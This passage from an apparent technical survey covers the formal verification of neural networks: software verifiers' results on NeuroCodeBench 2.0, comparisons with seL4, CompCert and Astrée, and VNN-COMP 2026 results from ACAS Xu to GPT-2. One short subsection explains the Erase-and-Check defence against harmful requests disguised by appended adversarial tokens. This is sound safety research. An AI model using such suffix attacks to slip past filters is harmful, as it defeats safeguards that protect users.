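NeuroCodeBench 2.0, the source of the SAT ReLU networks described earlier, contains 912 C programs. They range from single mathematical functions to networks with about 170,000 parameters. Each program takes an arbitrary input that satisfies the precondition, runs the function or network on it, and calls an error function if the postcondition fails. The verifier has to decide whether any input leads to that call. The postcondition always holds in 450 programs and can fail in 462, so random guessing would be right about half the time.

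Manino and colleagues established the correct answers for mathematical functions and activation functions by trying every 32-bit input. They ran each network that approximates a polynomial of one variable on every representable number between −2 and 3. Other answers follow from how they built the network. For example, a Lipschitz constant of 1 limits how much the output can change. This limit is proved for real numbers, and the benchmark applies it to floating-point code, but no tool's verdict contradicted it.

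The evidence is weaker for 331 programs that the researchers translated from VNN-COMP. For the 206 in which the property fails, they confirmed a known counterexample by running the C code. For the other 125, they relied on proofs about real numbers. They began with 208 failing properties but discarded two, about 1%, because none of the known counterexamples violated them in C. That percentage is a rough estimate of how often a fixed implementation changes the answer for an ordinary network.

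Each verifier had 900 seconds of processor time, 15 gigabytes of memory and four processor cores per program. The researchers used the versions and settings the tools' developers submitted to SV-COMP 2024. All five researchers work on one of the tools, ESBMC, but they did not modify it for the study.

### Verdicts by tool

On average, the tools gave a correct verdict on 11% of the programs and an incorrect one on 3%. CBMC produced almost half of the correct verdicts and more than half of the incorrect ones. The last column of the table shows scores under SV-COMP's rules, which award 2 points for a correct proof and 1 for a correct counterexample, and deduct 16 for a false alarm and 32 for a false proof. The maximum score is 1,362.

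| Tool | Correct | False alarms | False proofs | No verdict | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBMC | 371 | 121 | 0 | 420 | −1,499 |
| ESBMC | 162 | 0 | 0 | 750 | 238 |
| Pinaka | 115 | 82 | 0 | 715 | −1,153 |
| PeSCo | 49 | 0 | 10 | 853 | −247 |
| CPAchecker | 37 | 0 | 0 | 875 | 55 |
| UAutomizer | 36 | 12 | 0 | 864 | −147 |
| 2LS | 14 | 0 | 0 | 898 | 26 |
| DIVINE | 9 | 0 | 0 | 903 | 15 |

Four of the eight tools would have scored higher by answering "unknown" every time. Nearly all the incorrect verdicts came within the first few seconds.

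### From single layers to complete networks

| Programs | Number | Average correct | Average incorrect | CBMC correct | ESBMC correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single layers | 86 | 42% | 4% | 69 | 72 |
| Activation functions | 57 | 25% | 16% | 23 | 27 |
| Mathematical functions | 58 | 16% | 14% | 22 | 25 |
| Lipschitz-bounded networks | 108 | 9.8% | 0% | 55 | 16 |
| SAT ReLU networks | 96 | 7.6% | 4.4% | 41 | 16 |
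| Polynomial approximation | 96 | 6.6% | 0% | 45 | 6 |
| Hopfield (recurrent) networks | 80 | 5.9% | 3.8% | 36 | 0 |
| Reinforcement learning | 296 | 3% | 0% | 80 | 0 |
| Probability density | 35 | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 |

ESBMC solved 62% of the programs with a single function or layer, but only 5% of those with a complete network. The single layers were small, with 2 to 10 values each.

On the SAT ReLU networks, ESBMC solved all twelve programs with five variables, four programs with eight variables and none with more. The largest five-variable network has 40 hidden ReLUs and 322 parameters. On the Lipschitz-bounded networks, ESBMC completed proofs only for layers of four neurons, though it sometimes found counterexamples for wider layers.

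The last two groups in the table are the programs from VNN-COMP. Network verifiers had already decided all of their properties under real arithmetic, but CBMC was the only software verifier to solve any of them.

The polynomial networks show that these tools can fail on properties that are not hard to decide. Each network has one input, which the precondition limits to an interval 0.1 wide. Between 2 and 3, an interval of that width contains about 420,000 representable numbers, so a computer could run the network on all of them in seconds. Yet ESBMC reached the 15-minute limit on 90 of the 96 programs.

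### Long formulas and little to discard

CBMC and ESBMC are bounded model checkers, which copy the body of each loop as many times as it runs, up to some limit, and translate the resulting list of assignments into a formula for a solver. With ordinary programs, they may have to stop copying before covering every possible execution. The loops in feedforward network code only step through rows and columns of known size, so the tools can copy them completely.

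The resulting formula is very large because the solver usually has to work on individual bits to account for rounding exactly. Each number has 24 significant binary digits, so one multiplication takes up to 24 × 24 = 576 one-bit products, which further logic has to add up and round. Knowing the weight in advance removes the products for its zero digits, perhaps half of the total. The widest layers in the reinforcement-learning networks have 256 neurons, and two such layers in succession have 65,536 weights between them. Multiplying by all of these weights takes about 19 million one-bit products, before any addition.

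ESBMC may not finish building the larger formulas. On the SAT ReLU networks, its memory use rose with network size and then dropped sharply above about 6,000 parameters. Manino and colleagues attribute the drop to ESBMC timing out while still building the formula, which usually takes less memory than solving it.

Rounding also invalidates the algebra that network verifiers use to keep formulas short. In the two-neuron network, x2 cancels when a verifier adds z1 = x1 + x2 and z2 = x1 − x2. But if x1 is 2^−30 and x2 is 1, a computer using 32-bit floating-point numbers rounds z1 to 1 and z2 to −1, so their sum is 0 instead of 2·x1. A tool that has to be exact can't replace z1 + z2 with 2·x1 unless it also bounds the rounding error. For the same reason, fixing the activation pattern no longer reduces the problem to an ordinary linear program.

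Software verifiers normally save work by slicing, which removes code that can't affect the property. Adding library code that a program never used, for example, hardly changed most tools' results. In a dense network, almost every neuron can affect the output, so slicing removes very little. Fixing a ReLU's phase doesn't remove much either, since every neuron still runs.

### Mathematical functions without exact definitions

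Of the 912 programs, 180 call functions such as expf or tanhf from C's mathematical library. The 1999 C standard leaves their accuracy to each implementation, so the program text does not determine the exact result. CBMC often lets such a function return any number, sometimes within a sensible range. This is a cautious way to treat an unknown library, but it produces false alarms. For example, CBMC could "disprove" that the exponential function increases by assigning 5 to expf(0) and 2 to expf(1).

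To remove this ambiguity, the researchers supplied the functions' source code from MUSL, a C library. CBMC's false alarms fell from 121 to 25 and Pinaka's from 82 to 5, with little change in their correct verdicts. At least some of CBMC's false alarms had another cause, since it had raised 24 on SAT ReLU networks, which do not call these functions.

Other tools did worse with MUSL. CPAchecker's incorrect verdicts rose from zero to 17, PeSCo's from 10 to 45 and ESBMC's from zero to three. UAutomizer, DIVINE and 2LS returned "unknown" for all 912 programs. CORE-MATH, a library of correctly rounded functions with formally verified algorithms, removed fewer of CBMC's and Pinaka's false alarms than MUSL did, but it did not increase any tool's number of incorrect verdicts.

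### Progress since 2018

In *NeuroCodeBench*, Manino, Menezes and colleagues (2023) tested six verifiers on an earlier version of the benchmark, which had 607 properties, and found many incorrect verdicts. SV-COMP adopted that version for its 2024 edition, and developers fixed many of the errors before the competition. To see longer-term changes, the researchers ran older and newer versions of ESBMC on the 912 programs.

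| ESBMC version | Correct | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 110 | 83 |
| 2019 | 170 | 123 |
| 2020 | 166 | 123 |
| 2021 | 211 | 115 |
| 2022 | 421 | 315 |
| 2023 | 436 | 295 |
| 2024 | 162 | 0 |
| 2025 | 231 | 10 |
| 2026 | 114 | 0 |

The apparent leap in 2022 came from a bug in ESBMC's k-induction, a method for proving properties of loops. The tool declared hundreds of programs correct without a valid proof, and many of them happened to be correct. Nobody found the bug until the first NeuroCodeBench was released. On this benchmark, the 2026 version solved about as many programs as the 2018 version but was more reliable, making no errors.

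### Comparison with ordinary programs

SV-COMP 2026 was the first edition to include NeuroCodeBench 2.0, but it did not publish separate results for the network programs. Neither *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB* (Beyer and Strejček, 2026) nor the competition's score table (SV-COMP, 2026) lists a category for them. The floating-point category can't include them all, because it contains only 429 programs with a violation and NeuroCodeBench has 462. Manino and colleagues extracted the results for these programs themselves and found that some tools had improved, but less than after the first version of the benchmark was added to the competition.

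Verifiers check the same kind of property in the competition's ReachSafety category as in NeuroCodeBench, with the same limits on time and memory. CPAchecker solved 8,053 of the 14,375 ReachSafety tasks, or 56%, with two false alarms and no false proofs. Its 2024 version solved 4% of NeuroCodeBench. One variant of ESBMC solved 51% of the ReachSafety tasks with no wrong answers, while the 2026 version in the table above solved 12% of the network programs.

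Network programs make up at most 6% of the ReachSafety tasks, so they hardly affect this comparison. The choice of the other tasks matters more, because nearly half belong to a single group in which every property holds. The best tool solved 44% of the tasks in the category for code from real systems, such as Linux drivers, which covers several kinds of property. Software verifiers therefore leave many ordinary programs unsolved too, but they do much worse on networks.

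Part of the gap comes from features the tools lack rather than from the structure of networks. 2LS returned "unknown" for 894 programs, although only 180 call the mathematical functions it rejects. Some of CPAchecker's 318 errors came from memset, a standard C function that fills a block of memory. A setting mentioned in the error message would have enabled support for memset, but the researchers had kept the competition settings. Almost a third of inconclusive results came within seconds, which suggests that the tools rejected those programs without much analysis.

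Better language support would not remove the timeouts on complete networks, because the formulas would still be enormous. The difficulty comes from combining the networks' structure with a bit-by-bit treatment of rounding, since real-valued verifiers handle the same dense layers and exhaustive testing is enough for the polynomial networks. Manino and colleagues plan to adapt linear bounds and branch and bound to floating-point arithmetic. Such a tool could avoid most of the bit-level work, but it would need rounding-error bounds like those described earlier, which can be too wide to prove a property.

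## How do the largest verified networks compare with the largest verified programs?

Automatic tools have checked programs of several million lines for run-time errors. The largest network in VNN-COMP 2026 has 138 million parameters (weights and biases). The two sizes are hard to compare because the proofs establish very different properties. In both fields, the largest systems have proofs of fairly weak properties, and the strongest proofs cover much smaller ones.

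### seL4, CompCert and Astrée

seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that manages memory and decides which program runs. In 2009, Klein and colleagues completed a proof that its roughly 8,700 lines of C follow an abstract specification of every system call. The proof matches steps. If a state of the C program corresponds to a state of the specification, then after any step of the C program, the specification permits a step to a state that corresponds to the new one. As with a loop invariant, the match then persists however long the kernel runs and whatever other programs ask of it. One consequence is that the kernel never crashes by following an invalid pointer.

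The seL4 proof took about 200,000 lines of script for the proof assistant Isabelle, or 23 lines for each line of C. Klein and colleagues estimated the effort at about 20 person-years, with 11 spent on seL4 itself and the rest on tools and libraries that other projects could reuse. Their theorem assumed that the compiler, the hardware, the start-up code and about 600 lines of assembly code worked correctly. In 2013, Sewell, Myreen and Klein removed the assumption about the compiler for one family of processors by checking the compiled kernel against the C code. The seL4 Foundation now maintains the proofs, which apply to particular processors and configurations.

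CompCert is a C compiler with a correctness proof in another proof assistant, Coq. According to Urban and Miné, the theorem states that the compiled program is equivalent to its source, provided the source has no undefined behaviour, such as reading past the end of an array. In 2009, CompCert's main author, Xavier Leroy, reported that the work took 42,000 lines of Coq and about three person-years. Two years later, Yang and colleagues reported finding more than 300 bugs in C compilers by testing them with randomly generated programs. They found no errors in the verified parts of CompCert after about six processor-years of testing.

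Astrée, the static analyser described earlier, proves a weaker property and needs no proof script. It shows that a C program has no run-time errors, such as overflows, invalid pointers or out-of-bounds array accesses. In 2003 it did this for the Airbus A340's flight-control software, a program of 132,000 lines, in 80 minutes with no false alarms. According to Urban and Miné, it now handles programs of a few million lines with very few false alarms. For the division program from the first section, Astrée would check that no variable overflows, but not that the program divides correctly.

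Aircraft makers combine these tools so that each one establishes what another assumes. Engineers use Frama-C, a deductive verifier, to prove that individual C functions meet their contracts, and SMT solvers complete 95% of the checks automatically. Those proofs assume there are no invalid pointers or overflows, which Astrée proves for the whole program. Astrée's result also satisfies CompCert's condition on the source code, so CompCert's theorem extends the other results to the machine code that runs on the aircraft.

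### ACAS Xu in 2017 and 2026

Reluplex was tested mainly on the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks in 2017. Each network has 300 ReLUs and about 13,000 parameters, and single problems took between seconds and days, with some never finishing. VNN-COMP 2026 allowed 116 seconds for each of 186 problems on these networks. Ladner and colleagues report that the verifiers α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and PyRAT solved them all, with 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples. PyRAT took less than three seconds on each of the first 45. Faster hardware accounts for part of the improvement.

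Many of these properties cover a large part of the input space. The one quoted in the first section applies to every encounter in which the intruder is distant and slow and the aircraft itself is fast. That condition is more like a program's precondition than like the neighbourhood of a single image.

### VGG16

VGG16, the largest network in the 2026 competition, has 13.6 million ReLUs and 150,528 inputs, one for each colour value of a photograph. The benchmark has 18 robustness problems with a combined time limit of six hours, an average of 20 minutes each. α,β-CROWN proved all 18, Vibecheck 16, and PyRAT and NeuralSAT 15 each. No tool found a counterexample.

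The problems allow changes to anything from a single pixel to all 150,528 values. α,β-CROWN solved every problem, so its proofs include the case where all the values may change. Ladner and colleagues do not say how large the permitted changes are, which determines how strong the results are.

If only one pixel may change, most of the network is irrelevant to the proof. The first convolution reads windows of 3 × 3 pixels, so the change reaches nine positions with 64 values each, or 576 of the layer's 3,211,264 values. Each further convolution extends the affected square by one position on each side, and each pooling layer, which keeps the largest of four neighbouring values, roughly halves its width. Across all layers, at most about 420,000 ReLUs are affected. The other 97% receive the same inputs however much the pixel changes, so their phases are fixed.

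If every pixel may change, this argument does not establish whether any ReLU is active or inactive. The verifier then has to show that the changes are too small to switch most of the ReLUs.

### Vision transformers

The competition's two vision transformers classify CIFAR-10 images and have 68,000 to 76,000 parameters, making them about 2,000 times smaller than VGG16. One has two layers and the other has three. Each of the 200 problems allows every colour value to change by 1/255. ACT claimed 200 proofs, but they are hard to check. Among the other tools, α,β-CROWN had the most proofs with 123, followed by Vibecheck with 111, PyRAT with 70 and NeuralSAT with 63.

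These success rates don't show that a small transformer is harder to verify than VGG16, because the proposers removed every problem that a basic linear-bound method could solve easily and allowed only 100 seconds for each of the rest. They also made the models easier to verify by using few layers and replacing layer normalisation, a standard part of transformers, with a simpler operation.

Transformers do pose a problem that ReLU networks avoid, because attention multiplies pairs of numbers that both depend on the input. Suppose a and b each lie in [−1, 1]. The tightest linear upper bounds on their product are

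a·b ≤ 1 + a − b and a·b ≤ 1 − a + b.

At a = b = 0, both bounds are 1, although the product is 0. Splitting the range of a at zero reduces the largest error from 1 to 0.5. Further splits reduce the error, but no finite number of them removes it, whereas a single split removes it for a ReLU.

Attention also contains the softmax function, which uses exponentials and a division. *Vertex-Softmax* (2026) gives exact bounds for this step when each attention score is known to lie within an interval. It notes that an earlier exact method for whole transformers works only with sparsemax, a piecewise-linear alternative to softmax.

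### What parameter counts measure

Results for α,β-CROWN on several benchmarks show how little the number of parameters indicates about difficulty:

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Proofs | Counterexamples | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| CIFAR-100 classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Collins Aerospace | 1.8 million | 1.2 million | 0 | 6 | 0 |
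| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000–67 million | 2 | 20 | 12 | 0 |
| Image generators (cGAN) | 0.5–68 million | 5 | 8 | 12 | 1 |
| VGG16 | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The lattice networks have up to 67 million weights but only two inputs, and many of the weights are zero because the proposer rewrote networks with several parallel paths as fully connected ones. Five tools solved all 32 lattice problems. With only two inputs, a verifier can divide the input region into small pieces, as it can with the five inputs of ACAS Xu. The number of inputs doesn't reliably predict how hard a network is to verify either. The Collins Aerospace network has the most inputs in the table, but four tools solved all six of its problems by finding counterexamples.

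The ratio of parameters to ReLUs also varies widely between layers. The first convolution of VGG16 has only 1,792 parameters but produces 3.2 million ReLUs, because it applies the same weights at every position. The first dense layer has about 103 million parameters, three quarters of the network's total, but only 4,096 ReLUs. A verifier has to store the weights and multiply by them, which affects its memory use and running time, but it searches over the unstable ReLUs.

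A lack of memory can still prevent an analysis from running. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, explain that standard implementations of bound propagation keep the weights and bound coefficients on a single graphics processor. They adapt two methods used to train large models to spread this data over several processors. This makes it possible to analyze larger networks but does not tighten the bounds.

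Difficulty also depends on the size of the input set, since small sets leave fewer ReLUs unstable. In the MetaRoom benchmark, which has networks of up to 7.4 million parameters, the network identifies an object while a robot's camera moves or turns by a tiny amount, for example a hundredth of a millimetre or 0.00025 degrees. α,β-CROWN solved 99 of the 100 problems and proved 93 of the properties. With larger movements, the same networks would be harder to verify, or the properties might be false.

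Lines of code are no better as a measure of difficulty. The Goldbach program described earlier has only a few lines, but nobody has verified it. The count also depends on notation. A programmer could write VGG16 as a few dozen lines of C with loops, or as a list of 13.6 million assignments, one for each ReLU.

### GPT-2

The smallest version of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has 124 million parameters, slightly fewer than VGG16. Recent work either covers only parts of the model or makes claims about the whole model that fall short of proof.

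*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) verifies individual layers. To understand a language model, researchers often train a replacement network for a layer, designed so that only a few of its neurons are active at a time and each has a recognisable meaning. Ladner and Althoff's verifier proves an upper bound on the difference between such a replacement and the original computation, for every point in a set that represents rewordings of a sentence. After the model's first layer, one kind of replacement typically stays within 1 of the original in every coordinate. The bounds become much looser in later layers. Searches for inputs that produce large differences also found growing differences there, so the verifier's imprecision does not explain all of the increase.

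Ladner and Althoff build a separate set for each layer from the values that reworded sentences produce there. Other allowed inputs might produce values outside these sets, so the results cannot be joined into a proof about the whole model. For that, a verifier would have to carry the set of reworded sentences through every layer, and Ladner and Althoff say that current tools do not scale that far.

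*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes certificates, covering the whole GPT-2 model, that the next token (usually a word or part of a word) stays the same under small changes to the numbers that represent the words inside the model, rather than to the words themselves. The method approximates the model by a linear function and adds an allowance for the error. But the researchers set this allowance by experiment, using a safety factor. With a factor of 1.5, the method certified 54% of 50 samples for changes within a radius of 0.002, but some of its certificates were false. With a factor of 2, the rate fell to 40%, and the researchers found no false certificates in 450 tests on GPT-2 and a much smaller model.

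A sound verifier cannot choose its error bounds this way. The tests on GPT-2 used 50 samples at each of three radii. If a method gave a false certificate for 5% of samples, a test of 50 independent samples would still find no false certificates about 8% of the time. The radii are also far smaller than the usual difference between the numbers that represent two different words, so even a sound version of these certificates would be little evidence of robustness to rewording.

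Another option is to rebuild the model from operations that a solver can handle more easily. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) describes a GPT-2-sized transformer that uses sparsemax instead of softmax and a variant of ReLU as its activation function. The researchers then replaced all 25 normalisation steps with affine maps and retrained the model on about 1.3 billion tokens. The final loss was only 0.0087 higher than before this replacement, so the model predicted text almost as well. A proof can still fail, however, because attention multiplies pairs of input-dependent numbers.

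The robustness property is false for many sentences. When Ladner and Althoff replaced one word with a synonym, GPT-2's predicted next token changed in 21% of cases. Some of those changes may be reasonable, since a different word can justify a different continuation. A verifier could detect the changes but could not determine which were errors.

### Guarantees around a language model

For larger language models, researchers have turned to other kinds of guarantee. *Vertex-Softmax* lists several and notes that they cover wrappers, distributions, tests or records of individual runs, not the model's worst-case behaviour.

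Erase-and-Check is a wrapper that protects a model against harmful requests disguised by extra text. It uses a filter that labels prompts as safe or harmful. Suppose an attacker can add up to 20 tokens to the end of a request. The wrapper checks the full prompt, then the prompt without its last token, without its last two, and so on up to 20, and rejects the prompt if the filter labels any version harmful. If the attacker added seven tokens, one of these versions is the original request, so the wrapper still blocks any request that the filter labels harmful on its own.

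This short proof works for a model of any size because it uses no facts about the model's weights. It proves nothing about what the model does with a prompt that passes the filter. People can only measure on examples whether the filter recognises harmful requests.

Probabilistic guarantees also do not require analysing the weights. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) describes a mode of the tool NNV that uses conformal prediction, a statistical method based on sampled inputs. This mode scales better to large networks, but its guarantees are only probabilistic. NNV's successor, n2v, has a similar mode. The 2026 results tables do not show which of these tools' results, if any, came from these modes.

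A simple version of the idea is to test random inputs. If 6,905 random inputs all satisfy a property, a tester can be 99.9% confident that fewer than 0.1% of inputs violate it. This calculation doesn't depend on the number of parameters. A verifier, however, proves that no input violates the property. In the two-neuron network from the first section, the property y ≤ 1.999 is false, since y = 2 at (1, 0), but only about 0.025% of inputs violate it. The tester's claim would therefore be true even though the property is false. About 18% of the time, 6,905 random tests would miss every violation, though an attacker who follows the gradient would find one quickly.

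### One image or every execution

seL4's theorem applies to every sequence of system calls. A robustness proof for a CIFAR-10 image with a radius of 1/255 covers up to 3^3072 images, or about 10^1466, because each of the 3,072 colour values can stay the same or move one step up or down. No test could cover so many. But they all look almost identical to the original, and the proof says nothing about the next photograph the network receives.

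The properties closest to seL4's theorem belong to very small networks. VNN-COMP's Cersyve benchmark has 12 networks with 1,000 to 4,000 parameters and between two and six inputs. Each one combines a controller, a model of the machine it controls and a certificate, which is a network that marks some of the machine's states as safe. The verifier must prove two statements about every state in a bounded region:

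- No marked state violates the safety constraints.
- If the machine is in a marked state, it will still be in one after the next step.

Together they imply that a machine starting in a marked state stays safe for any number of steps. The certificate therefore acts as a loop invariant, produced by training rather than written by a programmer. α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and NeuralSAT each settled all 12 problems, proving six and finding counterexamples to the other six.

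Like seL4's theorem, these proofs rest on assumptions about the physical world. They apply to a mathematical model of the machine, and a real machine may behave differently. In a related benchmark on the stability of a small drone, the model is itself a neural network trained to approximate the drone's equations of motion.

### Human labour and computing time

The regular track of VNN-COMP 2026 allowed 132 hours of running time for 3,373 problems, or less than two and a half minutes each on average. Nobody wrote invariants or proof scripts for individual networks. Users may still have to choose settings. Ladner and colleagues mention that the leading tools are complex to configure, although NeuralSAT runs without tuning.

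Astrée is a closer comparison for neural network verifiers than seL4. Like them, it runs automatically, proves a limited class of properties and sometimes fails to prove a true one. Urban and Miné observe that such analysers shift the effort from the user to the designer. The same is true of network verifiers, which build on years of research into bounds and search methods.

Writing the specifications also takes very different amounts of work. seL4's abstract specification has about 4,900 lines, which experts had to write and keep consistent with the kernel's design. A robustness specification consists of an image, a label and a radius, so a short script can generate one for each of 10,000 test images. A developer who retrains a network can rerun the verifier on all of these specifications, whereas a change to seL4's code can require experts to repair the proof by hand.
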